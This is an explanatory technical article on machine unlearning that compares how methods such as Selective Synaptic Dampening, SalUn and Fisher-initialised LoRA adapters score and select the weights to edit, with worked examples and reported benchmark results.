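# Choosing which weights to edit in machine unlearning: Fisher information, integrated gradients and top-k sparse updates

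## What unlearning asks for, and what it means to choose weights

Machine unlearning removes particular training data, facts or concepts from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Nothing marks which document a given value came from, so nobody can delete a record from a model as they would delete a row from a database. Cao and Yang proposed the problem in 2015, and much of the early work dealt with image classifiers. Language models added reasons for unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Negative Preference Optimization* that these models can output social security numbers or passages of novels that they memorised, and that a capable biology assistant could help someone build a weapon. Privacy laws in the European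 Union and California also give people a right to have their data deleted.

Many unlearning methods leave most of the model unchanged. They give each weight, or group of weights, an attribution score for how much it matters to the unwanted content, then change only those with the highest scores. Researchers call the search for the responsible parts "localisation".

### The standard: a model that never saw the data

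Take a model trained on a dataset $D$. The forget set $D_f$ holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ holds the examples on which the model should stay as it was. In the simplest case $D_r$ is everything else in $D$. The standard of comparison is a second model, trained from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of the field, write the task as a minimisation. Among the output distributions that a method can reach, it should find the one closest to the distribution $p^*$ of the retrained model:

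$$p_u = \arg\min_{p} \, \mathcal{D}(p, p^*)$$

This requirement differs from making the model fail on the forget set, because a model that never saw a document can still guess some of its contents. In a test on news articles in *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the original model scored about 63 on questions about the forget set, and the retrained model still scored 33. One unlearning method lowered the score to 0, which also fails to meet the definition above. That score is 33 points below the retrained model's, while the original model's is about 30 points above it.

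Retraining without the forget set counts as exact unlearning, and methods that need less compute are approximate. Retraining a large language model usually takes too much compute, and outsiders rarely have the training data. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore ask only that the model no longer memorise the forget set and that it keep everything else. The meaning of "memorise" depends on the test used.

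### The objectives that recur

The unlearning objective is the loss that an optimiser lowers to make the model forget. Most objectives share one form,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell_f] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell_r]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell_f$ pushes the model away from the forget set, $\ell_r$ holds it in place on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In the table, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before unlearning, $r$ is the first divided by the second, $\lvert y\rvert$ is the length of the answer, and $\beta$ is a tuning constant.

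| Objective | Loss on the forget set | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Runs training in reverse, lowering the probability of the forget-set answers |
| Gradient difference | $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | Adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to gradient ascent |
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$ | Lowers the same probability relative to the original model, with a push that fades |
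| SimNPO | $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/\lvert y\rvert}\right)$ | Replaces the comparison with the original model by a correction for answer length |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | $\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2$ | Pushes internal activations $h$ on forget-set text toward a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by $c$ |

The loss in gradient ascent has no lower bound, and its gradient does not shrink once the model has lost an answer, so further training eventually turns the output to gibberish, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. NPO multiplies the same gradient by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. With $\beta = 1$ and the probability down to a tenth of its original value, the weight is 0.18. Fan and colleagues propose SimNPO to address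 a problem they see in NPO's first steps, when the weight is close to 1 for every example, easy or hard, so NPO begins as gradient ascent and can damage the model early.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU, which acts on the middle of the network instead of the output. A second loss term keeps the activations on retain-set text near their original values.

### How experimenters measure forgetting

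*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the first of two widely used benchmarks, contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, all generated by GPT-4. An experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them and then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since these authors appear nowhere else, the reference model is easy to produce by fine-tuning another copy on only the remaining authors. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned and reference models' preferences between right and wrong answers, and a high value means that the test detects no difference. "Model utility" is the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so one very low score drags down the total.

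WMDP consists of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The model learned this knowledge in ordinary pretraining, and there is no retrained model to compare it with.

The choice of objective alone makes a large difference on TOFU. Fan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to forget 5% of the authors in the dataset. The model's utility started at 0.62. Gradient ascent reduced it to zero. Gradient difference kept it at 0.56, but forget quality stayed below 10⁻⁸. NPO reached a forget quality of 0.79 and SimNPO 0.99, with utility at 0.57 and 0.58. If two localised methods use different objectives, one may therefore beat the other because of its objective rather than the weights it edits.

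Other measures are meant to detect knowledge that a plain question misses. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given text was in its training data. It often requires training many comparison models, which Qiu and colleagues consider a drawback for models of this size. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer one must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the model needs the first 5 tokens (word pieces) of a 20-token answer, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

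### Score, select, edit

Qiu and colleagues separate two questions about any method that alters a trained model: how to modify the weights and which weights to modify. They note that a method can combine any answer to the first with any answer to the second. The objectives above concern how to modify the weights. A localised method also chooses which weights to modify, and it works in three steps.

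The first step is to score the weights. The most common scores use the gradient of the forget loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes. Some methods take the gradient's magnitude, some average its square over many examples (for a log-likelihood, this average is the diagonal Fisher information), and others add up gradients along a path, which yields integrated gradients. A method may also compute the gradient on the retain set and compare the two. Scores based on activations don't need gradients.

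A selection rule then turns the scores into a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which weights may change. Top-k selection assigns a one to the k highest-scoring weights and freezes the rest. The size of k needs as much scrutiny as the score, because freezing nine tenths of a model tends to limit the damage regardless of which tenth can change. A random mask of the same size is a fair control.

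The third step is the edit. Usually this means training on an unlearning objective with the mask $m$ applied to each update,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, (m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Some methods skip the training and shrink the selected weights directly, or set them to zero.

The thing that receives a score need not be a single weight. In the feed-forward layers of a language model, the neuron is a natural unit. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, write the output of such a layer as

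$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

Here $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on the current input (not an entry of the mask), and $v_i$ is its value vector, the row of outgoing weights through which the neuron writes to the rest of the model. Modules, such as an attention head or an entire feed-forward block, are larger units. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) try to match such modules to particular mechanisms. The largest unit is the layer. RMU updates weights in only three consecutive layers, which its designers found by trial, without an attribution score. A coarse unit includes many weights unrelated to the target, but the score for a fine unit rests on less evidence.

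### Three weights, three answers

A simple example is a model with three weights, of which the edit may change only one. We have measured the average squared gradient of each weight on the forget set and on the retain set.

| Weight | Forget | Retain | Forget minus retain | Forget divided by retain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 50 |

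Ranking by the forget score picks A, ranking by the difference picks B, and ranking by the ratio picks C, all from the same measurements.

Weight A matters most to the unwanted content but almost as much to everything else, so it probably does some general job. C has little effect on either the retain set or the forget set. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that moving a weight raises each loss in proportion to its score times the square of the distance moved. For every unit of loss added on the forget set, A then adds 0.89 on the retain set, B adds 0.033 and C adds 0.02. This favours C, but C has to move about 2.4 times as far as B to have the same effect on the forget set, and the approximation gets worse with distance. If the edit allows only a small step, B achieves six times as much forgetting as C.

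The ratio is also sensitive to small errors in the retain score. If C's retain score were 0.002 instead of 0.001, a difference that sampling noise could easily produce, its ratio would drop to 25 and B would rank first. If the edit may change two weights, ranking by either the forget score or the difference selects A and B, while ranking by the ratio selects B and C. The selection rule matters as much as the score, and both must be judged together with the edit that follows.

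### Precise, erased, brittle

Writers on unlearning use "precise" in two senses. Maini and colleagues use it for an edit that causes little loss of the knowledge and abilities the model was supposed to keep. They check for this loss on other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts, moving further from the target each time. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) uses "localisation precision" for the extent to which an unlearning method changes the weights that store the target knowledge. An edit can be precise in one sense but not the other. If a weight stored the unwanted fact but also supported other knowledge, changing it would target the right place and still cause harm. An edit elsewhere might keep the fact from reaching the output without harming anything else.

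Blocking of that kind is suppression, which stops the model from expressing knowledge that remains in its weights. Erasure removes the knowledge from the weights. A mask limits what can be erased, because any knowledge held entirely in frozen weights is still there after the edit, however well the model behaves. Ren and colleagues argue that a data-protection law may require erasure, while suppression may be enough for a developer who wants to keep a chatbot from giving harmful instructions.

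A good benchmark result does not show whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. Ren and colleagues tested this on TOFU with three groups of invented authors: some to forget, some to retain and some that the model had never seen. The model's internal representations of all three groups started out alike. After unlearning, the retained and never-seen authors were still close together, but the "forgotten" ones had moved far away. If the model had never been trained on the forgotten authors, their representations should have stayed close to those of the never-seen group. It is therefore more likely that the model still recognised them and suppressed the answer. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the weights. Existing methods barely altered the vectors that encoded a concept, whereas ablating those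 vectors removed the knowledge.

Forgetting is brittle when a small later change to the model reverses it. Experimenters usually check for this with a relearning test, in which they train the model a little further and then ask the old questions again. Fan and colleagues, for instance, retrained on a fifth of the forget set. Suppressed knowledge is likely to return quickly, but a model can also learn a fact anew from the retraining examples. In more informative versions of the test, experimenters therefore retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts and ask about others.

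Localisation rests on the hope that knowledge is stored in a small part of the model that a good score can find. Editing only that part would then erase the knowledge and leave the rest of the model as it was. Lee and colleagues question whether the weights that store a fact are the only ones, or even the best ones, to change when removing it.

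## Selective Synaptic Dampening: shrinking weights with high Fisher information

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removes data from a trained model by shrinking some of its weights toward zero, with no further training. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) chose those weights by their Fisher information. SSD is now a standard baseline for image classifiers, though some researchers have found weaknesses in the Fisher information score and in the code that computes it.

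### Deriving the score

A classifier with weights $\theta$ gives each possible label $y$ of an input $x$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so their derivatives with respect to any one weight $\theta_i$ add up to 0. Because the derivative of $p$ equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, this means that

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i} = 0$$

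The gradient of the log-likelihood therefore averages to zero when the labels come from the model's own predictions. Differentiating a second time produces a term with the squared gradient and a term with the second derivative, and the two must cancel. Averaging over inputs then gives

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[-\frac{\partial^2 \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i^2}\right]$$

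This is the diagonal Fisher information of weight $i$. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, or more than 100 trillion entries for a network of 11 million weights, so practitioners keep only the diagonal.

The expression on the right is the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood, the usual training loss. Near a minimum, changing $\theta_i$ by $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} F_i \delta^2$, so a high $F_i$ means the predictions depend on that weight. The middle expression takes little compute because it needs only first derivatives, which ordinary training computes anyway.

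### When the usual shortcut departs from the curvature

The two sides are equal only if the labels come from the model, which is how *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) defines the Fisher. Most unlearning code takes the labels from the dataset instead and computes the "empirical Fisher",

$$\hat F_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

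A model with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose it gives label 1 the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$ and label 0 the probability $1 - p$. The gradient of the log-likelihood is $1 - p$ for label 1 and $-p$ for label 0, and the Fisher information and the curvature both equal $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. The empirical Fisher at that $p$ is $(1-p)^2 = 0.0001$ if the label in the dataset is 1, which is 99 times too small, and $p^2 \approx 0.98$ if the label is 0, which is 99 times too large.

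These errors cancel if the model's confidence is justified. When one label in a hundred is 0, the average squared gradient is 0.0099 again. But a network that has memorised its training set may be 99% confident and right every time, so there are no large gradients from wrong predictions to offset the tiny ones. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) concludes that the empirical Fisher does not generally capture curvature and that the conditions under which it would are unlikely in practice. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of classifiers for brain recordings, likewise treats the empirical Fisher as a measure of sensitivity to noise when a model's predictions differ from the data.

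This is awkward for unlearning because the model has often fitted the examples to be removed very well. Their gradients are close to zero, so the score for the forget set depends mostly on the few examples the model still gets wrong.

### From pruning to forgetting

Scores of this kind were first used to make networks smaller. In optimal brain damage (1989), LeCun, Denker and Solla used second derivatives to estimate how much deleting each weight would raise the loss, then removed the weights with the smallest estimated effect. A network that learns a second task tends to get worse at the first. To reduce this forgetting, Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017, which uses the Fisher information to estimate which weights were important to the earlier task and penalizes changes to them.

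Unlearning reverses the aim and disturbs the important weights. Fisher forgetting, introduced by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto in 2020, adds random noise to all the weights, with more noise for those that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. Foster and colleagues tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with "rocket" as the class to forget. Accuracy on the other 99 classes fell to 1.2%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The procedure took about eight hours, while retraining from scratch took half an hour. Foster and colleagues designed a competing method, but they note that Tarun and colleagues had already reported both the loss of accuracy and the long running time.

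### How dampening works

Foster and colleagues expected some weights to be specialised, mattering a lot to a few training examples and little to the rest. They start with a crude version of their method that zeroes every weight with non-zero importance to the forget set. This would destroy the model, because nearly every weight has some effect on nearly every image. The next version zeroes a weight only if its importance to the forget set is more than $\alpha$ times its importance to the retain set.

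The final version makes two further changes. Write $F_i^f$ for the importance of weight $i$ on the forget set and $F_i^D$ for its importance on all the training data. The procedure computes $F_i^D$ once, after training, and stores it. When a deletion request arrives, it computes $F_i^f$ and updates the weights by the rule

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} \beta_i \theta_i & \text{if } F_i^f > \alpha F_i^D \\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_i^D}{F_i^f},\, 1\right)$$

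where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the selected weights shrink. Take $\alpha = 10$, $\lambda = 1$ and a weight of 0.8 with importance 0.5 on the forget set and 0.02 overall. The ratio is 25, which passes the threshold. The factor $\beta$ is 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and the weight becomes 0.032. If its importance on the forget set were 0.18, the ratio would be 9 and the weight would stay at 0.8.

Selective Synaptic Dampening selects weights by a threshold rather than taking the top k, so the number of weights it changes is not fixed in advance. In the rocket experiment, it changed 1.7% of them.

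Dampening replaced pruning because pruning treats a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Protecting the retained data then requires a large $\alpha$, which selects too few weights for effective forgetting. Shrinking each selected weight in proportion to its specialisation was meant to ease this trade-off, but at the published settings it differs little from pruning. Any selected weight has a ratio above $\alpha$, so $\beta$ is always below $\lambda/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, every selected weight loses more than 90% of its value. In an experiment on faces, Foster and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 50 and $\lambda$ to 0.1, so every selected weight lost more than 99.8%.

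The other change replaces retain-set importance with full-data importance for convenience. The retain set differs with each request, so scoring it each time would require keeping the training data. Full-data scores can be stored and the data deleted. In one timing test, storing the scores saved 84% of the computation SSD needs. Foster and colleagues argue that the two scores are nearly the same when the forget set is small.

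The substitution makes the threshold stricter, because the overall average includes the forget set. If the forget set makes up a share $q$ of the data, the ratio of its average to the overall average cannot exceed $1/q$. A CIFAR-100 class has 1% of the images, so a threshold of 10 against all the data corresponds to about 11 against the retain set. CIFAR-20 sorts the same images into 20 broader classes with 5% each, so the same threshold corresponds to 19. The same $\alpha$ is therefore stricter for larger forget sets.

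### The 2023 experiments

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on ResNet18, a convolutional network with 11 million weights, and on a Vision Transformer with 85 million. They used it to forget whole classes, subclasses (such as pictures of the sea from the class of natural scenes) and 100 random images. They measured accuracy on the retained data and on the forget set, and ran a membership inference attack. Each cell below lists percentages for the original model, the retrained model that SSD should match, and the model after SSD, in that order.

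| Forget set and model | Retained accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class "rocket", ResNet18 | 76.3 / 72.8 / 74.5 | 80.9 / 0 / 0 | 93.4 / 1.0 / 2.2 |
| Class "rocket", Transformer | 88.9 / 90.1 / 88.9 | 94.7 / 0 / 0 | 94.4 / 3.2 / 1.8 |
| Subclass "sea", ResNet18 | 82.4 / 81.3 / 81.7 | 96.3 / 91.5 / 75.4 | 90.8 / 52.1 / 21.8 |
| Subclass "sea", Transformer | 95.7 / 94.6 / 95.6 | 99.2 / 95.1 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 66.0 / 82.2 |
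| 100 random images, ResNet18 | 90.7 / 91.5 / 88.7 | 95.3 / 94.1 / 93.6 | 75.8 / 74.2 / 72.7 |

SSD did well on whole classes. It removed "rocket" from ResNet18 in 120 seconds, against 1,805 for retraining, and came close to the retrained model on all three measures. The subclass results were less even. A model trained without the sea photographs still classifies 91.5% of them correctly, because it has learned from other natural scenes. SSD took ResNet18 well below that level and left the Transformer near its original accuracy. Two competing methods overshot further on the attack score, reducing it to 4.5 and 0 for ResNet18. Overshooting can itself reveal that someone deleted the data, which researchers call the Streisand effect.

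The random-image test hardly distinguishes successful forgetting from doing nothing, because retraining without 100 of the 50,000 images changes the model so little that an untouched model would also score well. SSD lowered accuracy on the retained data by two points.

The experiments also do not isolate the value of the score, because Foster and colleagues compared SSD with other complete methods and not with a random mask of the same size. They did not run a relearning test. They tuned $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ on only two classes, which caused problems when they ran the method on more classes for a follow-up paper. Forgetting "baby" cut ResNet18's accuracy on the retained data to 44%, compared with 73% for retraining. With "lamp", the Transformer still recognised 37% of the images it should have forgotten.

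### Scoring without labels

That follow-up is by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*. They keep the threshold and the dampening rule but replace the Fisher information with

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k; \theta) \rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

where $f(x_k; \theta)$ is the model's output for image $k$. The score measures how much the size of the output changes when a weight changes. It comes from research on networks that learn several tasks in turn, and it takes the magnitude of a gradient without squaring it, as SalUn does with the gradient of the loss. It needs no labels, which helps when a copyright holder supplies a pile of pictures that may or may not have been in the training data.

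The loss-free version forgot both "rocket" and "lamp" completely, and accuracy on the retained data stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. On "rocket" with ResNet18, any $\alpha$ from 5 to 25 worked. At $\alpha = 1$, retained accuracy fell to 17%, and at $\alpha = 50$ the model still classified 72% of the rockets correctly. The method forgot too much on the sea subclass, where ResNet18's accuracy on the forget set was 18%, compared with 91% after retraining.

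The new, loss-free score also needs fewer images. *UnAct* (2026) tests how many images of a class each method needs to come within a factor of two of its own best result. For classes of 5,000, 2,500 and 500 images, SSD needed every image, while the loss-free version needed 100, 25 and 5. Retuning $\alpha$ for each number of images, with a retrained model as a guide, did not fully correct SSD's failure on small samples.

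### Unstable results and an error in the code

SSD involves no random choices, so the 2023 tables report a standard deviation of zero for most of its results, but that zero applies to only one trained model. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 copies of ResNet18 from different random seeds and applied each unlearning method to all of them. When they removed whole classes with the original SSD code, the variance in retained accuracy between copies averaged 120, or a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. For three methods that train the model further, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points. They estimate that it would take several hundred trained models to estimate SSD's average retained accuracy to an interval two points wide. The variances differ greatly from class to class, so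 a few classes probably account for most of the instability.

Lanyon and colleagues also found that the published code does not compute the empirical Fisher. It averages the gradients within a batch of images and then squares the average, when it should square each image's gradient before averaging. If two images in a batch have gradients of +1 and −1 for some weight, the correct score is 1, but the code returns 0. The score also depends on which images share a batch, so random batching introduces randomness into a method that is supposed to be deterministic.

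For whole classes, correcting the order reduced the variance in retained accuracy from 120 to 93 but raised the variance in forget-set accuracy from 0.1 to 455, which is a standard deviation of 21 points. So the corrected SSD forgot a class in some copies of the network but not in others.

A likely reason is that Lanyon and colleagues left $\alpha$ at 10. Batches from the full training set mix all the classes, so many of their gradients cancel, whereas gradients from images of one class tend to point in similar directions. The faulty code would therefore have inflated the ratio of forget-set to overall importance, and a threshold tuned to inflated ratios would select too few weights after the correction. Lanyon and colleagues say the corrected version still needs tuning. The same correction nearly eliminated the variation in the loss-free method when that method was used to remove whole classes.

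### Deleting a single record

When SSD removes a class, it has hundreds of similar examples to work from. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, tested the removal of a single example. They trained a small network to give equal probability to every combination of colour and shape in a set of 16, 64 or 256 pairs, then tried to delete each pair in turn. A deletion counted as a success if a detector using samples of the model's output flagged it at least 90% of the time, and falsely flagged that pair at most 5% of the time when any other pair was deleted.

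SSD failed on every pair at every size. With 256 pairs, the pair SSD was meant to delete kept 100.02% of its original probability on average. Retraining left 0.03%, and 800 further steps of ordinary training on the remaining pairs left 0.05%.

Luo and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 10, which is strict for this task. With 16 pairs, the ratio cannot exceed 16, and a weight passes the threshold only if one record supplies more than 62% of its total importance. With 256 pairs, the requirement falls to about 4%, ten times an equal share, and SSD still failed. A lower threshold might have changed the result, but the 2023 experiments are little help in choosing one for a single record.

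The same evaluation included a different use of the diagonal Fisher. This update moves all the weights in one step,

$$\theta' = \theta + \frac{g - \bar g}{(n-1)(I + 0.01)}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the unwanted record, $\bar g$ is the average gradient over all $n$ records and $I$ is the average squared gradient. Dividing by $I$ means that, for a given gradient, a weight with high Fisher information moves less. The rule treats importance as a reason for caution, while SSD treats high importance on the forget set as a reason to intervene. It too succeeded for none of the pairs, and with 256 pairs it left 93% of the unwanted probability in place. With 16 pairs it had more effect but poor aim. The detector flagged 63% of the requested deletions, and in the worst case it raised a false alarm 71% of the time about a pair that should have stayed.

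*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that memorised examples occupy directions in weight space with low Fisher information, and that removing those directions harms performance on memorised examples much more than on others. This is compatible with SSD, which selects weights by a ratio and so tends to favour those with low overall importance. But removing these directions degrades memorised examples as a group and cannot target a single one.

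In *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) also argue for editing weights along which the training loss is flat. On a small network for handwritten digits, updating the layer with the lowest average curvature repaired the most damage from wrongly labelled training data. In their abstract, however, they recommend editing the weights with the highest curvature, which contradicts both their argument and that result.

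### Fisher scores in language models

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, use Fisher scores to decide where training should start rather than which weights to shrink. Their method builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices, which has far fewer numbers to adjust. Normally $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros. Cha and colleagues found that models trained this way forget slowly, and that pushing them to forget faster damages their other abilities.

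They first divide each weight's empirical Fisher information on the forget set by its value on the retain set. They sum these ratios along each row of $W$ and take the square root to get the row's importance. A standard matrix factorisation then finds the product $BA$ that best approximates $W$, weighting errors by row importance. The adapter starts at $BA$, and they subtract $BA$ from the frozen matrix so that the model's output is unchanged before unlearning begins. The adapter now contains the part of $W$ that the scores associate with the forget set, so training changes that part directly.

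This is looser than a mask, since an adapter can still change any entry of the matrix. The scores also share the empirical Fisher's weakness that tokens the model already predicts well produce very small gradients. The two larger models in the experiments below already predicted more than 92% of the forget-set tokens correctly, so many of those tokens would have contributed very little.

Cha and colleagues tested the method on three GPT-Neo models, each of which had to forget 32 passages memorised in pretraining. The adapters had 0.7% to 1.6% as many trainable parameters as the full model. Training stopped when the model reproduced the passages no better than text it had never seen. They used two objectives, gradient difference and their own "inverted hinge loss", which lowers the probability of the correct next token only relative to the most likely alternative and so cannot grow without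 limit. The table shows how the results changed when the adapters started from Fisher-based values instead of ordinary ones. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Objective | Epochs needed | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | Gradient difference | 8.6 → 7.4 | 40.8 → 42.0 | 129.4 → 89.5 |
| 125M | Inverted hinge | 11.4 → 6.0 | 41.9 → 42.2 | 32.9 → 24.0 |
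| 1.3B | Gradient difference | 19.3 → 7.8 | 45.0 → 44.2 | 31.8 → 54.5 |
| 1.3B | Inverted hinge | 20.0 → 13.0 | 47.1 → 48.3 | 14.9 → 14.7 |
| 2.7B | Gradient difference | 14.0 → 6.8 | 45.9 → 44.8 | 61.1 → 68.7 |
| 2.7B | Inverted hinge | 17.8 → 10.3 | 49.6 → 49.6 | 22.2 → 16.0 |

The Fisher-based initialisation made forgetting faster in every case. It also preserved the model's other abilities at least as well when used with the hinge loss, but with gradient difference it did more damage in the two larger models because it sped up that objective's runaway behaviour along with the forgetting. Some of the speedup may be unrelated to Fisher information, since any initialisation that places a large component of $W$ in the adapter gives training more to act on than random values and zeros do.

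The TOFU results follow the same pattern. With the hinge loss, the Fisher-based initialization brought the models toward the retrained reference in fewer epochs, with little loss of utility. In some Llama 2 runs, unlearning overshot, and forget quality peaked and then declined.

When Cha and colleagues trained all the weights of the three GPT-Neo models with the hinge loss, perplexity was 18.1, 11.0 and 10.7, close to that of the original models and lower than with any of the adapters. Reasoning accuracy was also slightly higher than with the Fisher-based adapters at all three sizes. In these experiments, training only adapters took less compute but harmed the models' general performance more than training all the weights.

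## SalUn: updating only the weights with the largest gradients

SalUn, short for "saliency unlearning", scores each weight by the size of its gradient of the loss on the forget set. It freezes the half with the smallest gradients and unlearns by training only the rest. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the idea from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. Researchers who remove concepts from image generators still use SalUn as a baseline.

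### The mask and the edit

Let $\theta_o$ be the original weights and $L_f$ the average loss on the forget set, computed with the correct labels. The mask is

$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \left|\dfrac{\partial L_f}{\partial \theta_i}\right|_{\theta = \theta_o} \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

By default, Fan and colleagues set $\gamma$ to the median gradient magnitude, so half the weights may change, or about 5.5 million in ResNet18. Selective Synaptic Dampening changed only 1.7% of the weights to forget "rocket".

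SalUn computes the mask once and can combine it with any unlearning objective. The standard choice for classifiers is random labelling, in which the model learns a wrong label $y'$ for each forget-set image while continuing to train on the retain set:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}[\ell(x, y')] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell(x, y)]$$

The score and the edit therefore use different gradients. As with the empirical Fisher, an image that the model already labels correctly with 99% confidence adds very little to the score. When the model is then trained to give that image a wrong label, the error is about a hundred times larger. The weights with the largest gradients for the correct label may not be the best ones to change when teaching the model a wrong one.

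### Averaging before taking the magnitude

SalUn averages the gradients over the forget set before taking the magnitude, so gradients of opposite sign cancel, as they do in the published code for Selective Synaptic Dampening. With a forget set of two examples, this cancellation can reverse the empirical Fisher's ranking of the weights.

| Weight | Gradient, example 1 | Gradient, example 2 | Magnitude of average (SalUn) | Average of squares (Fisher) |
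|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +3 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

If only one weight may change, SalUn picks B and the Fisher score picks A. Squaring alone would not alter the ranking, because a larger magnitude always has a larger square. The difference comes from the spread between examples:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k g_k^2 = \bar g^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

SalUn ranks weights by the first term on the right, while the Fisher score includes both terms. Neither ranking is right for every edit. A small change to A raises the loss on one example and lowers it equally on the other, so changing A does little to raise the average loss. But the loss on each example depends more on A than on B, so an edit that leaves A alone may leave much of what the model learned from them. Random labelling also changes the gradients, so A's gradients on the two examples may no longer cancel once training begins.

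SalUn does not compare the forget set with the retain set, so it can select weights that the whole model relies on. Its averaged gradient has a further weakness here. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over all the data is zero. If the forget set is a share $q$ of the data and the retain set is the rest, then

$$q\,\bar g_f + (1-q)\,\bar g_r = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |\bar g_r| = \frac{q}{1-q}\,|\bar g_f|$$

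for every weight. With a forget set of 10%, each retain gradient is one ninth the size of the forget gradient, and the two rankings are identical. Real training only approximates this, since it stops short of a minimum and usually includes a penalty on large weights. Still, the closer a model is to the minimum, the less its averaged gradients can distinguish weights that serve the forget set from weights that serve everything else.

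### Masked and unmasked updates in classifiers

Fan and colleagues ran their main test on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random 10% or 50% of the training images as the forget set. They compared each unlearned model with a retrained one on four measures: error rate on the forget set, accuracy on the retained images, accuracy on test images, and the share of forget-set images that a membership inference attack classified as outside the training data. The "average gap" is the mean difference across the four, in percentage points. The table shows how it changed when they added the mask to each of four objectives. One of these, influence unlearning, estimates what the weights would have been without the forget set and changes them directly to those values.

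| Objective | Forget 10%: no mask → mask | Forget 50%: no mask → mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling | 7.15 → 1.15 | 6.65 → 2.65 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 3.78 → 2.37 | 6.79 → 3.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.12 → 4.06 | 7.15 → 5.16 |
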